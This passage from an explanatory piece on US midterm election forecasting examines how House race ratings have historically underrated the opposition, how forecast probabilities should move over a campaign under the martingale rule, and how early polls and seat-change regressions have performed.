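The opposition won two-thirds of the seats that Cook rated as toss-ups, and the same share of those that Inside Elections and the Crystal Ball rated as toss-ups. It also won 95% of the seats that Cook rated as leaning its way, while the president's party won only 78% of the seats that Cook rated as leaning towards it. For the other two raters, the president's party won 69% and 72% of the seats they rated as leaning its way.

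In 2018, Cook rated 28 Republican-held seats as toss-ups at this stage, and Democrats won 23 of them. Even without those 28 seats, the president's party won only about 37% of the toss-ups.

The gap is larger earlier in the campaign. FiftyPlusOne pooled ratings from the last five midterms and found that the opposition won seats rated as toss-ups 180 days before the election, in early May, by an average of about 5 points. Seats that Cook rated as leaning against the opposition at that stage finished almost exactly tied on average. If results vary around the 5-point average with an illustrative standard deviation of 10 points, the opposition has a 69% chance of winning an early-May toss-up.

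FiftyPlusOne's explanation is that raters move competitive seats towards the opposition too slowly. The raters' changes fit this explanation. Inside Elections moved 16 House seats towards Democrats in December 2025 (Roll Call, 2025). Cook moved 19 towards Democrats and none towards Republicans in late October 2026 (Stanton, 2026, *Map Shows Closest House Races as Cook Shifts 19 Seats Toward Democrats*). It also moved nine towards Democrats the day before the 2018 midterm (The Hill, *Cook Report shifts 9 House races toward Dems day before election*).

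Raters also seem to start by treating the contest as even. Cook's first ratings for the 2026 midterm, in February 2025, listed 10 Democratic and 8 Republican seats as toss-ups (Steinhauser and Miller, 2025, *Top political handicapper reveals prediction for 'volatile' 2026 battle for House majority*). The final ratings also had 18 toss-ups, but Republicans were defending 14 of them.

### From 218 seats to 228

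Morris used this record to correct the ratings of September 2026. He first took the ratings literally, giving each party a 50% chance in a toss-up and the favourite about 70% in a Lean seat, 90% in a Likely seat and at least 97% in a Safe one. Adding up the Democrats' chances across all 435 seats gave them an expected total of 217 seats on both Cook's and Inside Elections' ratings and 220 on the Crystal Ball's. The average was 218, the smallest possible majority, so the ratings taken literally made control of the House a toss-up.

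Morris then replaced these percentages with the historical ones. The average rose from 218 seats to 228, and the Democrats' chance of a majority rose to 83%. Using Cook's own record, the total from Cook's ratings rose from 217 to 224. The 21 toss-ups account for about half of those seven seats, since 21 × (0.67 − 0.50) is about 3.6. Most of the rest must come from seats leaning to Democrats, because the literal reading gives the party a 70% chance in each, while the opposition has historically won 95% of such seats. Seats leaning to Republicans slightly reduce the gain, because the president's party has held 78% of seats leaning its way, rather than 70%.

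The 83% also allows for shared error, since on a normal curve centred on the expected 228 seats, it implies a standard deviation of about 11 seats.

Silver reached a similar conclusion in early August 2026 by converting ratings into margins. Lean Democratic might mean a 6-point Democratic lead, for example. Silver's model, FLIPR, then works out which national vote would fit all the ratings together. The ratings implied a Democratic lead of about 2 points, short of the roughly 4 points Democrats needed for an even chance of a House majority. The model's own estimate of the lead was about 7 points, well above that threshold.

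Silver thinks raters implicitly assume a tied national vote until late in the campaign. FLIPR corrects for this by shifting all the ratings to match its own national estimate. In August, this moved them 5 points towards Democrats.

The raters didn't necessarily read their own ratings literally. Morris wrote that the raters had the House as a pure toss-up, but that was an inference from the seat counts. Kondik (2026), in *Commentary By Kyle Kondik*, had said in March that Democrats were still favoured to win the House, and in September called the Senate "much closer to being a Toss-up than the House is". The Crystal Ball's overall judgment was better than a literal sum of its ratings, but readers who saw only the map could easily have missed it. In June, Jain (2026) complained in *The experts are wrong about 2026* that the experts seemed to expect a neutral or good year for Republicans. Both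 Cook and the Crystal Ball had more seats leaning Republican than Democratic at the time.

### How far to trust the correction

Morris has an interest in the comparison, since FiftyPlusOne competes with the raters for readers. The bigger problem is that the 131 toss-ups come from only four elections, and each election's toss-ups tend to go to the same party. If the seats were independent and the true chance were 50%, the standard error would be about 4 points, and the opposition's 67% would be nearly four standard errors too high. But suppose a typical year's split is about 20 points away from even, which is compatible with Cook's range of 54% to 100%. The average of four such years has a standard error of 10 points, and luck alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points about one time in eleven.

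The president's party also lost House seats in all four midterms, so the table doesn't show what happens in a year like 1998 or 2002. Morris says the bias goes back to 1990, but the published figures begin in 2010.

There is still a good case for some correction. The president's party usually loses ground at midterms, polls tend to move against it, and raters plausibly miss part of this because they are slow to react. As with the polling shift in the previous section, it makes sense to shrink the correction rather than drop it. Half the correction gives Democrats 223 seats and, with the same standard deviation of 11, about a 69% chance of a majority, which is still hard to call a toss-up.

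The correction also overlaps with the polling shift, because some of the toss-ups the opposition won were probably evenly matched 45 days before the election and moved toward the opposition later. A forecaster who uses Morris's percentages and also adds the full shift would count some of that movement twice.

Applying the same historical percentages every time can overcorrect the ratings when the opposition has only a small lead, because raters who assume a tied national vote are then nearly right. Using the current polls, as Silver and FiftyPlusOne do, reduces that risk. The 2022 midterm shows the danger of always leaning towards the opposition. Inside Elections expected Republicans, then the opposition, to gain 13 to 30 seats, according to Roll Call (2022), but they gained nine. An even split of its toss-ups would have put the gain near the bottom of the forecast range. During the same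 campaign, the Cook Political Report moved many seats towards the Democrats, the president's party, which it called rare in a midterm. It said this happened because it had issued most of its first ratings when Democrats were near a low point.

A defender of the raters can also argue that a toss-up rating is a category and was never meant as a probability. Cook's definition and history both support this. Jasny recounts that Cook once had a general policy of rating incumbents no worse than Toss Up unless they were under indictment, so the category included some incumbents whom Cook might have expected to lose. Vulnerable incumbents at a midterm mostly belong to the president's party, so such a policy would make Cook's toss-ups go against that party more often. But Cook began to move away from the policy in the 1990s, and it probably explains little about the midterms since 2010.

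If "toss-up" is only a category and not a probability, Morris hasn't shown that the raters made a mistake. But then nobody should forecast the result by giving each party half the toss-ups. Readers have to supply their own probability, and the record of past toss-ups is a better source for it than the label.

The ratings are much better at ranking seats. In Morris's table, the success rate of the president's party never rises as the ratings become less favourable to it. Silver uses the ratings for this purpose. Raters may know about a weak candidate or a private poll missing from a model's data, which helps to rank seats even if every rating is 5 points too favourable to the president's party. But adding ratings to FLIPR's other data has typically corrected only one or two calls out of about 500 races.

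### When every toss-up falls the same way

The president's party can also win the toss-ups, as it did in 2020 under Donald Trump. Cook Political Report's *2020 Final House Race Ratings* (2020) listed 27 toss-ups, with Republicans defending 18 and Democrats 9. Republicans won all 27, as Charlie Cook recalled two years later in the Cook Political Report.

This was a presidential year, so it doesn't contradict the midterm pattern, and the cause was probably different. Polls overstated support for Democrats nearly everywhere, so shifting the ratings towards the generic ballot could have made the forecast worse.

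If the 27 seats had been independent coin-flips, the chance of a Republican sweep would have been one in 134 million. Shared error makes a sweep much more likely. Suppose the final margin in each seat is the sum of a shared error and a separate error, all drawn from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. A party wins all n seats only if the shared error in its favour is larger than each of the n separate errors against it. Each of these n + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of a sweep is 1 ÷ (n + 1), or one in 28 for 27 seats.

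In 2026 the sweep went to Democrats, who won all 18 of Cook's final House toss-ups and all 13 of Inside Elections', along with all five seats that Inside Elections had tilting Republican. By the same formula, Democrats had a one in 19 chance of winning all 18 of Cook's toss-ups if those seats were truly even, so the sweep alone is only modest evidence that they weren't. Cook's other ratings show how large the error was.

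| Cook's final 2026 House rating | Seats | Won by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Solid Republican | 160 | 156, with 2 in runoffs |
| Likely Republican | 17 | 9 |
| Lean Republican | 18 | 8 |
| Toss-up | 18 | 0 |
| Lean, Likely or Solid Democratic | 222 | 0 |

These were final ratings, made when raters are usually no longer so cautious, yet Republicans did worse in nearly every category than the president's party had done in past midterms with ratings from 45 days out. Raters' slowness to change their ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the final polls also understated Democrats. The categories were still in the right order, but Likely Republican seats were hardly safer than Lean Republican ones. Five of the eight Likely Republican seats that the party lost were in North Carolina, where a single district map failed in several places at once. Jasny had found only two wrong Solid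 ratings among more than 7,000, but Democrats won two Solid Republican seats in one night, North Carolina's 6th district and Tennessee's 4th.

The Crystal Ball had no toss-ups left and predicted that Democrats would win 239 seats. They won at least 260. It picked the wrong winner in 23 of the decided seats, and Democrats won 22 of those. Kondik wrote "We should have gone bigger" in *Notes on the State of a Wipeout*, two days after the vote.

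Cook's six final Senate toss-ups were Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio and Texas, and Democrats won them all. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports margins of about 4 to 6 points in the first five states and 12 points in Texas. A shared error of 6 or 7 points could have turned the first five wins into losses, so those races were close even though one party swept them.

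This also affects how to read a Senate map in June. The Crystal Ball favoured Republicans that month because Democrats had to win all four of its toss-ups. If the seats were independent coin-flips, the chance of Democrats winning all four was one in 16. If half of the variation was shared, it was one in five. Democrats were underdogs either way, but both figures assume that each seat was even, and June toss-ups in a midterm have tended to lean towards the opposition, at least in the House.

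## How a coherent probability moves between June and November

The methods so far turn a lead or a map into a probability on a single day. Most forecasters publish a new figure every day or week until November, and readers judge the changes as well as the figures. How much a forecast should move depends on how much of the uncertainty the campaign itself can remove. A swing from 50% to 70% and back can be right even though it looks unreliable, and so can a forecast that stays at 50% all summer and looks as if nobody is updating it.

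### The martingale rule

A coherent forecaster can't expect their probability to rise or fall. Someone who expects to say 70% next month already has reason to believe 70% and should say so now. A sequence of probabilities with this property is called a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given what is known today, equals its current value.

The proof takes one line. Let X be 1 if the party wins the chamber and 0 if it doesn't, so that the probability on any date is the expected value of X given the information on that date. Then

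E[next month's probability | today] = E[ E[X | next month] | today ] = E[X | today] = today's probability.

The middle step is the "tower property" of conditional expectation. If you average what you would believe next month over everything you might learn by then, you get what you believe now. In *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, Clayton (2019) uses this property to show that forecasters obey the rule if they update one consistent model by conditional probability, whatever the model assumes about how polls behave.

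"Expect" here refers to the average, not the most likely outcome. Suppose a court ruling in July has a 30% chance of helping the opposition. The forecast will rise to 64% if it does and fall to 44% if it doesn't. The average is 0.3 × 64 + 0.7 × 44 = 50, so 50% is the right figure today, even though a fall is more likely than a rise.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win unless they commit a gaffe, which is equally unlikely on every day of the campaign. If the chance of getting through all 155 days from 1 June to 3 November without one is 50%, the forecast rises by a fraction of a point on each quiet day and reaches 71% halfway. Despite this steady rise, the average halfway forecast to expect on 1 June is still 50% (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50), because there is a 29% chance that a gaffe will have taken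 the forecast to zero by then.

A forecast can be coherent under this rule and still be inaccurate. Someone who says 50% every day until the votes are counted follows the rule, and so does a model that starts from the wrong figure and updates properly from there. The rule also assumes that the forecaster keeps the same model. *The election is coming*, a post on the blog where Gelman writes, points out that forecasters are free to alter their models partway through, and such a change can move a probability even when nothing has happened in the campaign.

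### Polls that move on schedule

The rule is compatible with the evidence that midterm polls drift towards the opposition, because it applies to the probability, not the poll lead. A forecaster who expects the opposition to gain 1.7 points by November has already included that gain in the expected result. If the gain arrives on schedule, the expected result stays the same. The polls give the forecaster a reason to revise it only when they move differently from what was expected.

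A forecast that is only a polling average doesn't have this protection. *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting on prediction markets* (2023), from the same blog, explains that predictable poll movements make such a forecast rise and fall in a way that breaks the martingale rule. The standard example is a temporary rise in the polls after a party convention. Discounting such a rise in advance, as Silver Bulletin's model did in 2024, is right in principle, because a rise that everybody expects carries no information. The 2024 discount was a mistake only if forecasters should have known that no rise was coming.

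The probability should also move as the election approaches, even if the lead stays the same. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) notes that a 5-point lead early in a game reveals much less about who will win than the same lead near the end. For example, a party might have an expected result 2 points better than it needs, with no further shift expected. As in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 4 points for drift in opinion from 1 June and 3 points for the error in the final polls.

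| Date | Standard deviation of remaining error | Chance of winning with an unchanged 2-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 5.0 points | 66% |
| Mid-August | 4.1 points | 69% |
| Early October | 3.5 points | 72% |
| Eve of the election | 3.0 points | 75% |

In June, the forecaster couldn't have counted on this rise, because the advantage might have shrunk. Across all the ways the campaign could go, including those in which the party falls behind, the probability on the eve of the election still averages 66%.

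In a midterm, an unchanged lead is especially good news for the president's party, because forecasters expect that party to lose ground. Suppose the opposition leads by 2 points in midsummer, needs to win by 4 to take control, and usually gains 1.7 points between then and the election. Its expected margin is 3.7 points, and with a standard deviation of 5 points its chance of control is 48%, a toss-up. If it still leads by 2 points on the eve of the election, its chance is 25%, which makes the president's party a 3-to-1 favourite.

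### Taleb's case for a forecast that stays near 50%

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, thinks election forecasts move far too much. In *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2017), he treats a forecast as the price of a binary option, which pays 1 if the candidate wins and nothing otherwise. If the forecaster's prices rise and fall predictably, a trader can buy from the forecaster at a low price and sell back at a higher one. This is the martingale rule stated in terms of trading profits, and Clayton accepts it.

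The dispute is over Taleb's next claim, which he presents as a standard result in quantitative finance. When what a bet depends on becomes more volatile, the bet's price should move closer to 50% and also "become less variable over the remaining time to expiration". On this view, if a lot could still change before an election, the forecast should stay near 50% and barely react to the polls. Taleb contrasts this with 2016, when some forecasters gave Donald Trump a chance of between 0.1% and 3%, and others revised a forecast from 48% to 15%.

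The first half of the claim is true. For a fixed lead, more uncertainty brings the chance of winning closer to 50%, as the earlier sections showed. Clayton objects to the second half, because the lead won't stay fixed if opinion is volatile. Higher volatility makes each point of lead count for less, but it also makes the lead move more, and the two effects cancel.

It takes only a few steps to see this. Suppose a party's margin over what it needs starts at zero and follows a random walk, moving by a small unpredictable amount each day. Divide the campaign into two equal halves. The movement in the first half, A, and in the second half, B, are independent, and both follow a normal curve with standard deviation s. Halfway through, the forecaster knows A but not B. The party wins if A + B is above zero, so its probability of winning is

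p = Φ(A ÷ s).

Dividing A by s removes the volatility, so A ÷ s has a standard normal distribution whatever the value of s. Φ converts that number to its percentile, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So a forecast that starts at 50% is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100% at the halfway point, whether opinion moves by a hundredth of a point a day or by a whole point.

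By the same reasoning, when a share f of the time has passed, p = Φ(z × √(f ÷ (1 − f))), where z is a standard normal number that measures how well the campaign has gone for the party. For a forecast that starts on 1 June, the chance that it lies outside the range from 25% to 75% is 24% after a quarter of the time (about 10 July), 50% after half (about 17 August) and 70% after three quarters (about 25 September).

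By this standard, the movements in 2016 don't look extreme. Clayton reports that FiveThirtyEight's probability for Hillary Clinton ranged from 55% to 85% over the last five months, and a random walk that stays close to a tie can produce swings like that from very small changes in the polls. A fall from 48% to 15% isn't suspicious in itself, because a coherent forecast that starts at 48% will fall to 15% or lower between 52% and 61% of the time. It must do so at least 52% of the time because the party loses that often, and each time its forecast has to reach 15% or lower on the way to zero. It can do so at most 61% of the time because at least 85% of the parties that fall that low must go on to lose, and 0.52 / 0.85 is 0.61. Whether the revision was justified depends on the evidence for it.

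Clayton also tried Taleb's own model, with the same very high volatility for the polls and the forecasts, and the forecasts still didn't settle near 50%. As volatility in the model grows without limit, a candidate's chance of winning approaches their estimated vote share, so the chance for someone expected to get 53% of the vote approaches 53%. This happens because a vote share confined between 0% and 100% ends up at one end or the other if it is volatile enough, which nobody expects of the national House vote.

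Taleb and Madeka (2019), in *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, replied that Clayton's letter was confused and that Taleb's paper had never assessed FiveThirtyEight. Taleb's paper doesn't name the site. In the reply, which Taleb reprinted in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they also objected that Clayton considered a special case, and that a price is an expectation and not a probability. Neither objection makes the claim correct, because one special case is enough to refute a general rule, and for a bet that pays either 1 or nothing, the expected payment is the probability of winning.

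Taleb's complaint does apply to forecasters who underestimate volatility. If the margin moves twice as much as a forecaster assumes, the forecast halfway through the campaign will be below 25% or above 75% about 74% of the time, instead of 50%. If the margin moves half as much as assumed, the figure is 18%. Swings between extremes can therefore be a sign of overconfidence, but a good forecaster's probabilities can also swing this way in a single campaign.

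### How a toss-up can last until election night

Some uncertainty about an election remains until the votes are counted, but the random walk assumes that news gradually removes all of it by the last day. Clayton argues, in a separate criticism of Taleb, that voters' intentions are never observed directly and that the result depends on votes, "not a final random sample of voters on election day". Even if a forecaster follows the polls perfectly, they may be wrong in a way that nobody discovers until the count.

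So drift comes out bit by bit during the campaign, while the final miss comes out all at once on election night. Let d be drift's share of the total variance. When a share f of the time has passed, the forecaster has learned only a share f × d of what there is to learn, and the formula becomes

p = Φ(z × √(fd ÷ (1 − fd))).

The table gives the chance that a forecast of 50% on 1 June has left the range from 25% to 75%. No good source establishes the relative size of the two errors, so each column uses an assumed ratio. The second column uses the standard deviations from the running example.

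| Time passed | Drift only | Drift 4 points, miss 3 (d = 0.64) | Drift 3 points, miss 3 (d = 0.5) | Drift 1.5 points, miss 3 (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 24% | 12% | 7% | under 1% |
| Half | 50% | 33% | 24% | 4% |
| Three quarters | 70% | 48% | 38% | 11% |
| Eve of the election | 100% | 61% | 50% | 18% |

If the two errors are the same size, the forecast on the eve of the election is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, a spread the pure random walk reached by mid-August. It has a 20% chance of still being between 40% and 60%. If most of the uncertainty is in the final miss, as in the last column, that chance is 39%, and the chance of being between 25% and 75% is more than 80%.

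A forecast that stays near 50% for five months can therefore be a sensible response to the news. If most voters have made up their minds and the polls may all be wrong in the same direction, a forecaster can learn little in October, and a contest that was even in June may well still be even. This is another answer to critics who thought the near-even presidential forecasts of 2024 amounted to giving up.

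Polarisation pushes midterms in this direction, because it reduces drift but not the final miss.

Taleb's steady forecast is therefore sometimes right, but not for the reason he gives. A forecast stays near 50% when the campaign won't resolve the remaining uncertainty. If opinion is volatile and the polls measure it well, the forecast should move a lot.

### Movement and what it should buy

Augenblick and Rabin used the martingale rule to derive a test of whether a forecaster changes their mind too often. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, movement must equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

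To see why, let p be today's probability and p′ tomorrow's. Because the average of p′ is p, the average squared change is

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p².

The average fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p + E[p′²] = E[p′²] − p²,

which is the same. Adding up the days extends the result to a whole campaign. At the end the uncertainty is zero, so a forecast that starts at p should have total movement of p(1 − p) on average. That is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.21 for a 70% favourite and 0.09 for a 90% favourite.

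Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two coin tosses will both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to 0%, and the movement is 0.0625. If the first lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

Because the changes are squared, one large revision counts for much more than the same change made in small steps. A single jump from 55% to 85% is movement of 0.09, but the same rise in six steps of 5 points is only 0.015. Small changes can still add up if the forecast keeps reversing. A forecast that alternately rises and falls 3 points each day from June to November has total movement of about 0.14, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the result.

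The polls' final miss also limits how much of the movement should occur before the election. If drift and the final miss have equal variances, the forecast's expected uncertainty on election eve is 1/6, so the expected movement during the campaign is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, or about 0.08. The remaining 1/6, two thirds of the total, should come on election night. In the running example, with 4 points of drift and a final miss of 3 points, about 0.11 should come during the campaign and 0.14 on election night.

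These are averages, and a single campaign can differ greatly from them. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecast starting at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.1. Over 155 days, a forecast would have to change by more than 11 points every day to exceed that. They found no useful test for a single forecast that moves too little, because a case like the politician's gaffe can produce a long, coherent series of tiny changes. As with calibration, judging a forecaster's movement convincingly requires many contests.

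The test also can't detect a predictable move in either direction when the forecast is 50%, which is the case that matters here. Over one step, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1) × (p − E[p′]), so it measures a tendency to drift back towards 50%. When p is 50%, the first bracket is zero, so the difference is zero whatever the forecaster expects to say next. A forecaster who says 50% while fully expecting to say 60% next month breaks the martingale rule but passes this test for that step.

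On the other hand, it catches a fault that calibration misses. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who bases each forecast only on the latest piece of evidence can be perfectly calibrated, because each forecast is right given that evidence. But the forecasts keep moving without ever becoming more certain. Anyone whose view of the House depends only on the latest poll is in the same position.

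They applied the test to three sets of data. A ratio above 1 means more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

| Whose probabilities | Data | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters of world events, 2011–14 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm for baseball games | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange, on five sports | 286,257 events | 1.05 |

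The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Random errors in their answers are unlikely to explain this, because a typical error would have to be about 13 points for someone who believed 50%. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, those with more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have more in the second half (a correlation of 0.71). The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, so people with money at stake might do better.

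On Betfair the excess fell to about 1% once the researchers removed very small trades. The baseball algorithm moved slightly too little, which shows that automatic updating doesn't guarantee coherence. Augenblick and Rabin suggest reasons why a sensible-looking method could fail, such as changes in the game since the algorithm's data were collected. None of the three data sets tests election models. The volunteers are the closest comparison for people who follow a campaign and revise their opinion as they go.

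### Too much reaction in June, too little in October

The errors behind the average of 1.20 could differ from stage to stage. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far. People therefore treat most news as moderately strong, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

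In the first experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and had to say which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, in proportions that varied from round to round. People reacted as if the card were more than twice as informative as it was when the decks were almost the same, and about two-thirds as informative as it was when they were very different. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at the point where the card indicated the right deck about 64% of the time. Most earlier experiments had used stronger evidence than that, which helps to explain why psychologists had mainly reported underreaction.

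The researchers then asked 500 basketball fans to update a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it. Prices in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index showed the same pattern. They moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified when the result was far off, and generally less near the end. For the options, the change came about two weeks before they expired.

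A June poll is a good example of weak evidence with an obvious direction. Suppose a poll is 1.1 times as likely if the opposition is going to win the House as if it isn't. It should raise a 50% forecast to 52.4%, but someone who gives it twice its proper weight goes to 54.8%. Suppose the evidence in the last week is 9 times as likely if the opposition is going to win. It should raise a 50% forecast to 90%, but someone who gives it only two-thirds of its proper weight stops at 81%.

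So readers, and perhaps betting markets, probably overreact to early-summer news and underreact to the final polls. This is an extrapolation, since none of these studies used elections. The results in sports and share indexes also become clearer before the end than an election result does. If much of the uncertainty comes from error in the final polls, even the last week's evidence may be weaker than it looks, and a cautious reaction to it would be correct.

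### Swings caused by who answers

Some poll movements should barely change a forecast, because few voters have changed their minds. In 2012 Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points in mid-September. After the first presidential debate on 3 October, which Obama was widely thought to have lost, Romney led by about a point. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) found that most of the swing came from a change in who was willing to answer polls.

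In two Pew Research Center surveys in 2012, Obama led Romney 51–42 in September and was tied with him 46–46 just after the debate. But the share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or Democrats had become less willing to answer polls.

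Separate samples can't distinguish between these, so the researchers repeatedly interviewed the same people through the Xbox games console. More than 83,000 people had answered at least once before the debate. Most were young men, but there were enough others to reweight the sample to match the electorate. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, education and state, as most pollsters do, Obama's share of the two-party vote fell by 6 points in four days. When they also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, all recorded before the debate, it fell by only 2 to 3 points. About 0.5% of people switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched from Romney to Obama.

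A RAND Corporation panel, in which about 80% of members responded, also showed a much smaller swing than Pew. According to *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), two-thirds of the apparent swings in 2012 came from changes in who responded. The effect appeared again in 2016. YouGov's *Beware the phantom swings* (2016) reported that Trump's supporters were 4% less likely than Clinton's to take part in its poll after the release of the *Access Hollywood* tape, and that Clinton's were 3% less likely than Trump's after the FBI announced an investigation.

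A swing caused by a change in who answers polls usually reverses. By the third debate, Democrats were answering the Xbox survey as often as they had before the first debate. A forecaster who treats the whole swing as real when updating the probability should therefore expect to reverse much of that update later, which violates the martingale rule. Pollsters can correct for this by weighting by party or past vote. Where they don't, forecasters can discount sudden swings that coincide with a change in the partisan mix of respondents.

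Swings in midterm polls may need a smaller discount. In a reply to a critic on the political science site Good Authority, the researchers agreed that opinion should be unusually stable late in a presidential campaign, and that large, real swings do occur elsewhere. People know less about House candidates in June than about presidential nominees in October, so their midterm preferences can change more.

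Some of the president's supporters who are too discouraged to answer a poll may also be too discouraged to vote. *The Mythical Swing Voter* calls that idea speculative and notes that the shortage of Democratic respondents in 2012 didn't last. But turnout varies more between the parties at midterms, so a shortage that lasts all summer probably deserves more attention than one that follows a bad week.

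### How far news should move a 50% forecast

When a forecast is near 50%, small changes in the expected vote have a large effect on the probability of winning. *The election is coming* describes a calculation from 2012 in which a shift of 0.4 percentage points in Obama's expected vote share changed his chance of winning by 10 points. A 0.4-point change in one candidate's share changes the lead by 0.8 points, so the calculation implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 points in the lead. In early June of a midterm, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same shift would move a 50% forecast by about 6 points.

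A single poll should rarely shift the expected vote much. In a poll of 1,000 people, chance alone gives the measured lead a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and differences between pollsters' methods might raise that to 4. Suppose a forecaster has 16 equally good recent polls, and a new one shows the opposition doing 5 points better than their average. The estimated lead rises by 5 ÷ 17, or about 0.3 points, and the forecast goes from 50% to about 52%. With only four earlier polls, the new one gets a fifth of the weight, so the estimated lead rises by 1 point and the forecast goes to 58%. A forecaster who also uses fundamentals would move less.

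A month of polls can justify a much larger change in the forecast than a single poll, because sampling errors largely cancel and what remains is mostly real change. If drift between June and November has a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard deviation for one month is about 1.8 points. A month that goes 1.8 points better than expected for the opposition raises a 50% forecast to about 65%, and a month that goes 1.8 points worse lowers it to about 35%. About two months in three should produce a smaller change. If the standard deviation for the whole campaign is only 1.5 points, an equally unusual good month for the opposition raises the forecast to just 58%. Only unexpected movement should change the forecast. If the forecaster had already allowed for the opposition to gain half a point and it does, a 50% forecast stays at 50%.

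The first few polls after a major event are the least reliable guide to its effect. Suppose that a scandal breaks in June and the opposition's lead grows by 4 points within a week. If the whole change is real and lasts until November, a 50% forecast of an opposition win should rise to 79%. If only a third of it is real, as in 2012, the expected result moves by 1.3 points and the forecast should rise to about 61%. If half of that real change fades by November, the forecast should be 55%. The forecaster doesn't know in the first week which case is true, and should publish an average of the three forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is. Within a few weeks, polls that keep the same respondents or weight by past vote will show how much of the change was real, and the forecaster should then revise the forecast up or down accordingly.

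## How forecasts made months ahead have fared

A forecaster who publishes in June can't use the last five months of news before the election. Past forecasts give some idea of how much that reduces accuracy, but those published before the vote need to be separated from backtests on old elections. A backtest can cover many more elections, but its designer already knows who won, so a forecast published before the vote is better evidence if it is equally accurate.

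### How polls improve as the election approaches

In *Election forecasting*, Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien (2020) studied how much earlier forecasts could be made if forecasters accepted a little more error. They used more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries between 1942 and 2014. They found that the best trade-off between lead time and accuracy typically came two to three months before the election, although a country's political institutions could shift it. For a midterm on 3 November, that means early August to early September.

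June is earlier than that, but whether it is too early depends on what the forecast is for. A lobbying firm that needs months to prepare for new committee chairs might accept more error to get a forecast sooner.

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, measured how much an early poll is worth in US presidential campaigns since 1952. For each of the last 200 days before the election, they fitted the equation

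vote = α + β × polls,

where "vote" and "polls" are the share of the president's party in each, minus 50. With 200 days left, β was below 0.4. By the eve of the election it had risen to about 0.8. A 60–40 lead in April therefore pointed to a result of about 54–46, before adding α.

Andrew Gelman and Gary King explained in the early 1990s why presidential polls could vary so much when the results were fairly predictable. As Erikson and Wlezien (2012) summarize their explanation in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, campaigns tend to steer the vote towards fundamentals that observers can know in advance, such as the economy. Many people whose answers to pollsters in spring don't yet reflect those fundamentals vote in line with them in November.

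This evidence comes from presidential elections, and a midterm forecaster can't use the equation unchanged. Early in a presidential campaign, the polls understate support for the president's party, so α is positive. At midterms they tend to understate support for the opposition, so the presidential correction would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

But correcting the polls makes them much more accurate. Across five campaigns from 1988 to 2004, the latest poll missed the vote share of the president's party by an average of 4.5 points. When Erikson and Wlezien put the same polls through their equation, the average miss fell to 2.1 points, and averaging a week of these projections cut it to 1.7. If the errors follow a normal curve, an average miss of 1.7 points in one party's share means a standard deviation of about 4.3 points in the lead. That is close to the 5 points used for early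 June in the running example, although it is an average over more than six months, during which the polls steadily became more accurate.

These projections come from a careful backtest. The researchers estimated the equation for each election using only earlier elections, so the 1988 projections used no elections after 1984.

### Equations for the seat change

Some political scientists forecast midterms with a regression, which finds the weights on a few predictors that best fit past seat changes. They then put the current year's figures into the equation. These models can be used early because they need very little data.

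Abramowitz uses two predictors, the number of seats the president's party holds and its margin in the generic ballot. In the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, each extra point of margin was worth about 2.6 House seats, and each extra seat held cost the party about 0.54 seats. Abramowitz also calculated that Republicans, with 220 seats, would lose about 13 in 2026 if the generic ballot was tied. Together these figures imply

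seat change ≈ 106 + 2.6 × margin − 0.54 × seats held.

The political scientist Seth Masket, who writes the newsletter smotus, published a three-predictor equation in March 2026, fitted to midterms since 1950:

seat change = −49.9 + 5.3 × income growth + 1.2 × approval − 0.2 × seats held.

Income growth here is the percentage change in real disposable income per person from the second quarter of the year before the election to the first quarter of the election year. Forecasters know it by about the end of April. Approval is the president's average rating at Labor Day, in early September, so anyone forecasting in spring has to assume that the rating won't change.

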